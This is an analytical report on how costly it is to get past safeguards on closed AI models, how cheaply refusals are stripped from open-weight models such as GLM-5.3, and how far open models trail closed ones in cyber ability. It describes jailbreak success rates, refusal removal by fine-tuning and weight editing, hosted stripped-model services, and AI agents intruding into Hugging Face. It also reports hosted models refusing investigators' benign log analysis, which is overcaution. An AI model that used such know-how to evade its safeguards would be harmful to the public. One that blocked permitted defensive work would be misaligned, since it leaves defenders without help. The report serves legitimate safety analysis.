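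Single answers also get past the safeguards in more recent tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, maintained by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 70 on average to get one chemical weapons answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 to get one from Gemini 4 Neon. This fourfold difference is far smaller than FAR.AI's hundredfold one, although the two tests measure different things. An attacker can easily make 70 attempts if nobody is watching the account, so much depends on how quickly the host notices.

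### How the strongest defences improved

Anthropic described the predecessor of its present safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had an AI model generate examples of each, and trained input and output classifiers on them. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak for that version.

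The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mainly made this protection more precise and reduced the computing power it needs. A lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computing power. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations while it writes. Timm and colleagues consider such monitors harder to fool than text filters in many cases, because an attacker can disguise an answer's wording more easily than the model's internal representation of it. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a plain exchange classifier.

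Anthropic first deployed constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered safeguards with its ChatGPT Agent that July. These safeguards slowed outside testers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though the institute still broke every system it tested. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models become more capable.

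Having several layers also protects a developer from its own mistakes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the biosecurity organisation's tests of versions of OpenAI's model with and without the classifiers. One test asked for help in evading safeguards such as the screening of DNA orders. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused. The versions with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without classifiers. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the model itself had nearly stopped refusing these requests.

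### Whether a jailbroken model is less able

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. To test for this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with easily checked answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and compared their answers with those of the original models. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

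A tax of that size would matter more than most safeguards, since wrong answers set an attacker back so much when discovered late. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the tax disappears as models become more capable, probably because a stronger model can follow a convoluted prompt and still have enough ability left to answer the question. Developers therefore can't count on the tax to protect their most capable models. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and on topic, but not whether they were correct, so its prices are for getting detailed answers, some of which may be wrong.

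### Which requests models refuse

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that developers put their strongest refusals in the wrong place. They define the expected harm of an answer as

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out

and assume that the probability falls as the plan becomes more expensive to carry out, counting expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. They had an AI model rate harmful requests for severity and cost on scales that run up to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

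Chen and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests less often when they were cheaper to carry out. If safeguards followed expected harm, models would refuse most firmly when a request was both severe and cheap. Among requests of middling severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with 34.4% of the cheapest, 6.9% of the next cheapest, and none of the most expensive. People also mostly make cheap requests. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average cost ratings of 1.35 and 1.13, while ratings in standard safety tests were about one and a half times as high.

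The minimum-cost rule gives some support to the complaint. A plan that needs a laboratory and years of training is already hard to carry out, so a model's refusal adds relatively little difficulty. When a plan needs only the model's answer, refusal may be the only obstacle. However, a five-point scale can't show how much worse a pandemic is than a stabbing, and a developer could reasonably put most of its effort into preventing an unlikely disaster that would kill millions. Chen and colleagues also tested open-weight models, which have no host to run classifiers around them.

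When FAR.AI's testers sent requests without a jailbreak, the hosts of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model could answer, but none of the cyber requests. The testers also found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology, while both were cheap to break in cyber. OpenAI's host blocked most requests in both fields, and Anthropic's blocked all 360 in every field. SpaceXAI and Google evidently can filter requests, and at the time they did so mainly where the worst case was most severe.

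### What honest users pay

A host that blocks more dangerous requests usually blocks more innocent ones too, especially in computer security, where defenders and intruders need many of the same skills. Anthropic says its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block requests for malicious software and most other work with little defensive value. They also block authorised attack testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do every day, until the company has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are trustworthy.

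Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin around these categories, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers stop a large share of low-risk work and some that is entirely benign. Anthropic makes an exception based on marginal risk. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix flaws that many others could. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks also depends on what attackers can already do without them.

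In July 2026, the safeguards of hosted AI models hindered Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing AI models, while it was under attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by autonomous AI agents, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. Investigators tried to analyse the log with hosted models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the investigators first tried Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

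Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block, so by its own standard this was an error. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, but it did not take the case as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Trusted access could also help, but only for teams that have registered beforehand, since an identity check during a break-in would delay their response. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 just as easily as the investigators did.

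Biologists face similar obstacles. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In October 2026, one of Anthropic's models answered about 37% of the benign prompts, which include some close to the boundary with hazardous ones. In early November it answered 57%, while most other models' scores hardly changed. A host can therefore change how often a model refuses benign requests after its release, and users may find that it refuses work one month and accepts it the next.

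### What hardening one provider achieves

An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack and would accept any of the four models FAR.AI tested can choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. By FAR.AI's formula, that is Grok 4.5, at $206. If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to break, the attacker would still pay $206. If SpaceXAI matched their defences, the attacker would switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro at $581. The lowest price would reach $14,200 only if Google matched them too.

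Improving one model's safeguards does more good when attackers have no substitute for that model. If Fable 5 can find flaws that no other available model can, an attacker who needs those flaws has to get past Fable 5's safeguards, which are hard to break. This protection lasts until a model with weaker safeguards can find the same flaws.

In biology, all four providers' safeguards withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so the lowest price among them was high, although the tests may have missed some successes. Any one of the four could lower that price by releasing a capable model with weaker filters. In biology, as in cyber, what attackers pay therefore depends most on the efforts of the weaker providers. Timm and colleagues point out that the defences these providers lack are publicly described and already used by their competitors.

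That would still leave the models outside the group of four. FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every field it tested. An attacker who can do the job with a model like that has no reason to pay even $58.

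## What it takes to remove safeguards from open-weight models

FAR.AI's testers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro just by prompting it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can go further and permanently remove its refusals. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported doing this to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is nearly as good at building cyberattacks as one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The removal cost about $4,400. Most attackers don't need to spend that, because other people posted copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed within days of its release.

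### Why refusals come off so easily

A model learns most of its biology, chemistry and programming during its initial training, before its developer trains it to refuse requests. Refusal training changes when the model will share this knowledge but removes little of it, so an attacker only has to undo a small change made late in training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains that attackers often fine-tune a model to remove its refusals rather than to teach it anything harmful, because it already has the knowledge.

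Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it on new examples or edit the weights directly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Changing that part can leave the model's other abilities almost intact.

On a private machine, no host can ban the attacker after a failed attempt or send out a fix after a successful one, so a defence built into published weights also has to withstand every method invented after release.

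### The cost of stripping a model

Removing refusals was already cheap in 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all of them from Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200, using a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). The largest version they modified had 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. But Llama 2 could do little to help a serious attacker, even without its refusals.

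GLM-5.3, developed by Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI), is a much larger and more capable model, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Anthropic study is Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the team used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove the model's safeguards, which is the basis for the $4,400 figure. GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the removal and between 2% and 12% afterwards. It did no worse on science questions.

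The team estimated that people who had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. That is about three days on a server with eight GPUs, compared with eleven or twelve days for Anthropic's first attempt. On RAND's scale, $1,200 is slightly more than a lone novice can spend and well within a single professional's budget.

Running the model costs money too. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 320 gigabytes, so an attacker needs a server with several data-centre GPUs. Anthropic's figures imply a price of $2 per GPU-hour, so an eight-GPU server would cost about $16 an hour.

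A novice who can't set up a server can pay someone else to run a model with its safeguards removed. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that began selling subscriptions to such models in September 2026 and markets them for security testing and generating training data. The service has a host that could monitor customers, but its selling point is that the models don't refuse requests.

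| What the attacker pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Stripping GLM-5.3 for the first time | $4,400 |
| Stripping it with practice | $1,200 |
| Downloading a copy that someone else has stripped | nothing |
| Renting an eight-GPU server to run it | $16 an hour |
| Subscribing to hosted stripped models | $20 a month |

Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs far more than the $58 that FAR.AI needed to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but only one person or team has to pay for it. If a practised team spends $1,200 and a thousand people download the result, the cost is $1.20 per person, and each copy works for as long as its owner keeps it.

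### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues also measured how often three simple techniques got GLM-5.3 to help with harmful tasks in a simulated setting, trying each technique 50 times. According to Vonk, the model complied 64% of the time with a technique that needed only a prompt, 92% with one that needed more control over the model, and 100% after the team altered the weights. None of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

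Claude had two advantages over GLM-5.3. It resisted the prompt, which shows that its safeguards were stronger. Attackers also couldn't use the other two techniques on Claude, because Anthropic's service doesn't give customers enough control over the model. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, the second advantage would disappear, and somebody could presumably remove Claude's safeguards too.

A model without refusals is dangerous only if it can do something harmful. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%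 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed them all.

The team then had researchers work with the models directly. With 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of attacks. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In another session, the full model found new flaws in a popular browser.

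Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and Vonk points out that they don't mention the two weeks Z.ai says it spent on safety testing and hardening before publishing the weights. But anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with a closed Claude model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, but placed it about four months behind the best American models.

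### A model with nothing to remove

Some open-weight models refuse so little that attackers hardly need to remove their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks, along with biology tasks that could serve either legitimate research or weapons work. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

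Honest users might have asked for help with some of these tasks, but an attacker whose request resembled one of them would not have needed to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI, in its own *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

GLM-5.3 did refuse most clearly harmful requests before Anthropic removed its safeguards. Z.ai may have strengthened its refusal training between the two versions, or Anthropic's requests may have been more blatant than SaferAI's. Either way, getting past these refusals would cost an attacker at most the price of removing the safeguards, and nothing if a copy without them is already available.

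### Ready-made stripped models

Such copies are easy to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. That number doesn't show how many were capable enough to help a serious attacker, and many were probably small models or variants of one another. But people had uploaded stripped versions of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.3. One uploader claimed that a stripped GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests, which is consistent with Anthropic's result.

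Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how this applies to a model that has merely had its refusals removed. The developer of a free tool for doing this told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". Some people may have legitimate uses for such a model, although Hugging Face's own investigators were able to analyse their attack log with GLM-5.2's ordinary weights.

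In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had explicitly advertised it for offensive cyber work. It left up other stripped models by the same uploader, as well as models that other people had advertised for similar purposes. The creators of one said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

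Stricter enforcement would probably help a little. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but that this is different from making the results available to everyone. Losing access to ready-made copies could matter to a novice with less than $1,000, but it would matter less to a professional, who could pay for the removal. Stripped models would remain on other sites and private machines, and a novice who found one there would mainly face a greater risk of malware.

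### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's original training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another links harmful and harmless abilities, so that an attacker who trains the model to be more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. Both aim to make malicious fine-tuning so expensive or so damaging to the model that the attacker gives up.

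Kuo and colleagues tested simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning against small models with two such defences. The attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A proposed repair, which adds one of these attacks to the defensive training, reduced success by only 10–20%.

These defences failed as the minimum-cost rule predicts. They made fine-tuning harder, but an attacker could get the same knowledge by an easier route. A developer who tests a defence only against fine-tuning may therefore greatly overestimate the protection it gives. Kuo and colleagues also found that the defences generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions, so developers have a reason to avoid them even where they work.

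### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If dangerous material is filtered out of a model's initial training data, the model has no such knowledge for an attacker to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text related to biological threats, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, over ten times as much as earlier defences added after training could withstand. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

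This is the most promising result for any defence that stays in the weights, but it has a large gap because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. An attacker with a scaffold that searches the web could supply some of the missing material, although they would have to find it and recognise what was relevant. The models were also very small by today's standards. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned, and only tests on larger models could show whether it would.

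Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public. It also suits biology better than computer security. The dangerous parts of biology are a fairly small share of the subject, while much of the knowledge needed to break software is also needed to write and debug it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer that sees such skills as a selling point for defenders is unlikely to filter them out.

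### Staged release

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. None of these measures constrains an attacker who runs the weights privately.

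A staged release can still protect people if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic used the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview this way, and Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a flaw remains until somebody writes a patch and the people who run the software install it.

Two weeks is very little time for all of that. Defenders had longer to prepare for GLM-5.3 only because a closed model with similar abilities had come first. AISI finds that leading open-weight models perform on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, so defenders' preparation time comes mostly from this lag. An open-weight developer that caught up with the closed ones would have to withhold its weights for much longer than Z.ai did to give defenders as much time.

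Governments could ask for longer delays. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it did not cover open-weight models at the time of SaferAI's test. Review before release matters most for these models, because a developer can't withdraw them after release.

### Testing for the worst case before release

A developer can assume that attackers will remove a model's safeguards and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the researchers used malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and computer security, the two fields that worried them most.

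For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For computer security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the result with other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's high-risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what attackers could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

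This is a better way to judge an open-weight release than counting how often the model refuses, because it measures marginal risk directly and leaves out safeguards that won't last. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so few of them could have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss at the time.

OpenAI's method is much more useful today than its result. OpenAI could only test the techniques and tools it had in August 2025, and people with better ones will still be able to get gpt-oss. A newer scaffold might make the same weights more dangerous than OpenAI's worst case. OpenAI's o3 is also no longer a useful upper limit on what open-weight models can do. According to CAISI, by June 2026 GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 and had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk probably still holds,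 but mainly because attackers can now download a much stronger model.

By the same standard, GLM-5.3 looks very different. The previous GLM model had failed every task on Anthropic's harder cyber test, and the closed model that did slightly better than GLM-5.3 was available only to vetted users. Publishing GLM-5.3's weights therefore gave most attackers an ability they could not have obtained from another model without getting past strong safeguards or access controls. A later open-weight model with the same abilities would add almost nothing, since attackers already have GLM-5.3. A worst-case test can therefore help most just before the first open-weight model reaches a dangerous ability, while its developer can still keep the weights private.

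## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If an open-weight model can already do what an attacker wants, such as turning a browser flaw into a working attack, stronger safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT don't raise the attacker's costs. If no open-weight model can do the job, the attacker has to jailbreak a closed model, steal its weights, or work without one. Jailbreaking is often the cheapest of these routes, and making it harder then raises the attacker's costs.

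This protection ends when somebody publishes weights that are good enough for the task, so the capability lag is an estimate of how long a closed model's safeguards can protect people from misuse of its newest abilities. The lag begins when the closed model is released, even if its safeguards don't work well yet. If the lag is five months and the developer takes three months to fix a weak classifier, the fix gives only two months of protection. A new closed model begins a new lag, but only for the abilities it adds.

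### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model's score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

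AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' cyber abilities in July 2026. It gave models 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in websites, and allowed five attempts at each task. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, at every level from novice to expert.

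AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, gave a lag of six to ten months.

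The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the network, but on tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude. For tasks of that difficulty, an attacker would have reason to choose the open-weight model even if Claude had no safeguards.

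CAISI combines several tests into a single scale that accounts for the difficulty of each task. A model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so it succeeds about 91% of the time where the weaker model succeeds half the time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 in cyber and one from December 2025 overall, so it trailed by about four months in cyber and six overall.

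AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 did not manage to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

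An average score can hide whether a model ever completes the whole network attack, which is what matters most to an attacker. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If those rates are typical, an attacker needs about ten runs of Kimi K3 for each success, and fewer than two runs of the best closed models. Ten runs may still be cheap, but a real network, unlike the simulated one, would have defenders who might notice the nine failures.

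Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models range from four months, by CAISI, to six or seven, by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

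| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Single cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Single cyber tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
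| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement over GLM-5.3 probably comes from researchers measuring the lag to different dates. In October, two months after the launch, Epoch measured the age of the closed models that GLM-5.3 matched. Those models came out in April, so the lag was about four months at GLM-5.3's launch in August and about six by October. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days at its release to 93 days.

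The measured lag also depends on the test. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. On a public coding test the scores were closer, at 75.3% and 87.1%. Public test problems may have been in a model's training data, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

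Luck can have the opposite effect and make the lag look too long. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often done unusually well by chance. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get a lucky early pass. Most comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally, so the distance from the true frontier is larger than any of these figures.

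It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking in general. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber than a year earlier, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

These figures all measure past gaps, but defenders need to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed ones. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, one appeared to do so. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. Z.ai may have run the test differently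 from CAISI, but GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. Defenders who planned around an average lag would have had little warning of this release.

### Biology

None of these measurements gives a lag for biological weapons work, and AISI says readers can't infer anything about other fields from its cyber results. In CAISI's science tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On harder olympiad problems it scored 74.5%, while the closed models scored between 79% and 83%. The lag in textbook science therefore seems small, though scores above 90% leave little room for a better model to stand out. The tests also don't show whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

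CAISI also sent models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were accurate. If they were, an attacker would already have a cheaper route to at least some of this information than jailbreaking an American model. The safeguards on the newest closed models may still be on the cheapest route to anything in biology that only those models can do. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long that will last.

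### The Firefox experiment

In October 2026, Epoch tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the current version of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry studied the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes in the browser's source code before shipping them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker has to work out which changes fix security flaws.

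The team gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet and left it to work alone. The goal was to build a web page that would take a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

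A lone novice on RAND's scale could just about afford $1,000. But the team spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of six versions, which is too much for RAND's single professional but easily within a criminal group's budget. An attacker would pay most of the set-up cost only once, so a seventh version might again cost about $1,000. Others could also avoid most of the set-up cost once somebody shares a working set-up.

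Neither Z.ai nor any other host the team used blocked or refused the work. The team had described it as a security exercise, but says its actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. So for this attack, better safeguards on closed models would have left the cheapest route open.

GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Chrome, however, even after the team spent about another $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. As long as GLM-5.3 can't do this, an attacker targeting Chrome users has to find a more capable model or do more of the work personally. If a closed model can compromise Chrome, that model's safeguards still matter.

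The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That fix should make later attacks of this kind harder whichever model the attacker uses.

Other tests show that GLM-5.3's abilities are uneven. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once and never completed the other ten. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

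### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The capability lag also limits what a government can achieve by restricting a closed model. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Claude Fable on 12 June 2026. The White House then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that applied to all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with while keeping the models available, so it withdrew both. It has since restored Fable 5 worldwide.

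Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. That month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance including the US and UK, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren interpreted the warning to mean that governments could no longer restrict such abilities to people with good intentions.

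Uren's conclusion was probably premature. GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's later cyber tests, and its ExploitBench score was less than half that of Mythos Preview. In June, an attacker who needed the abilities of Anthropic's strongest models couldn't get them from GLM-5.2. Uren's argument became much stronger about 11 weeks after the withdrawal, when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

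A permanent withdrawal would therefore have kept abilities like those of Mythos Preview from most attackers for about 11 weeks, assuming they could have got past Anthropic's safeguards. It would also have kept the models from defenders. The case for withdrawal is stronger for abilities above GLM-5.3's level, because the protection would have lasted longer.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a scale that companies and governments could use to discuss how serious a jailbreak is. The Anthropic draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

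- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find the technique?

They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software. But if the answer to the question about existing tools is "no further", the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

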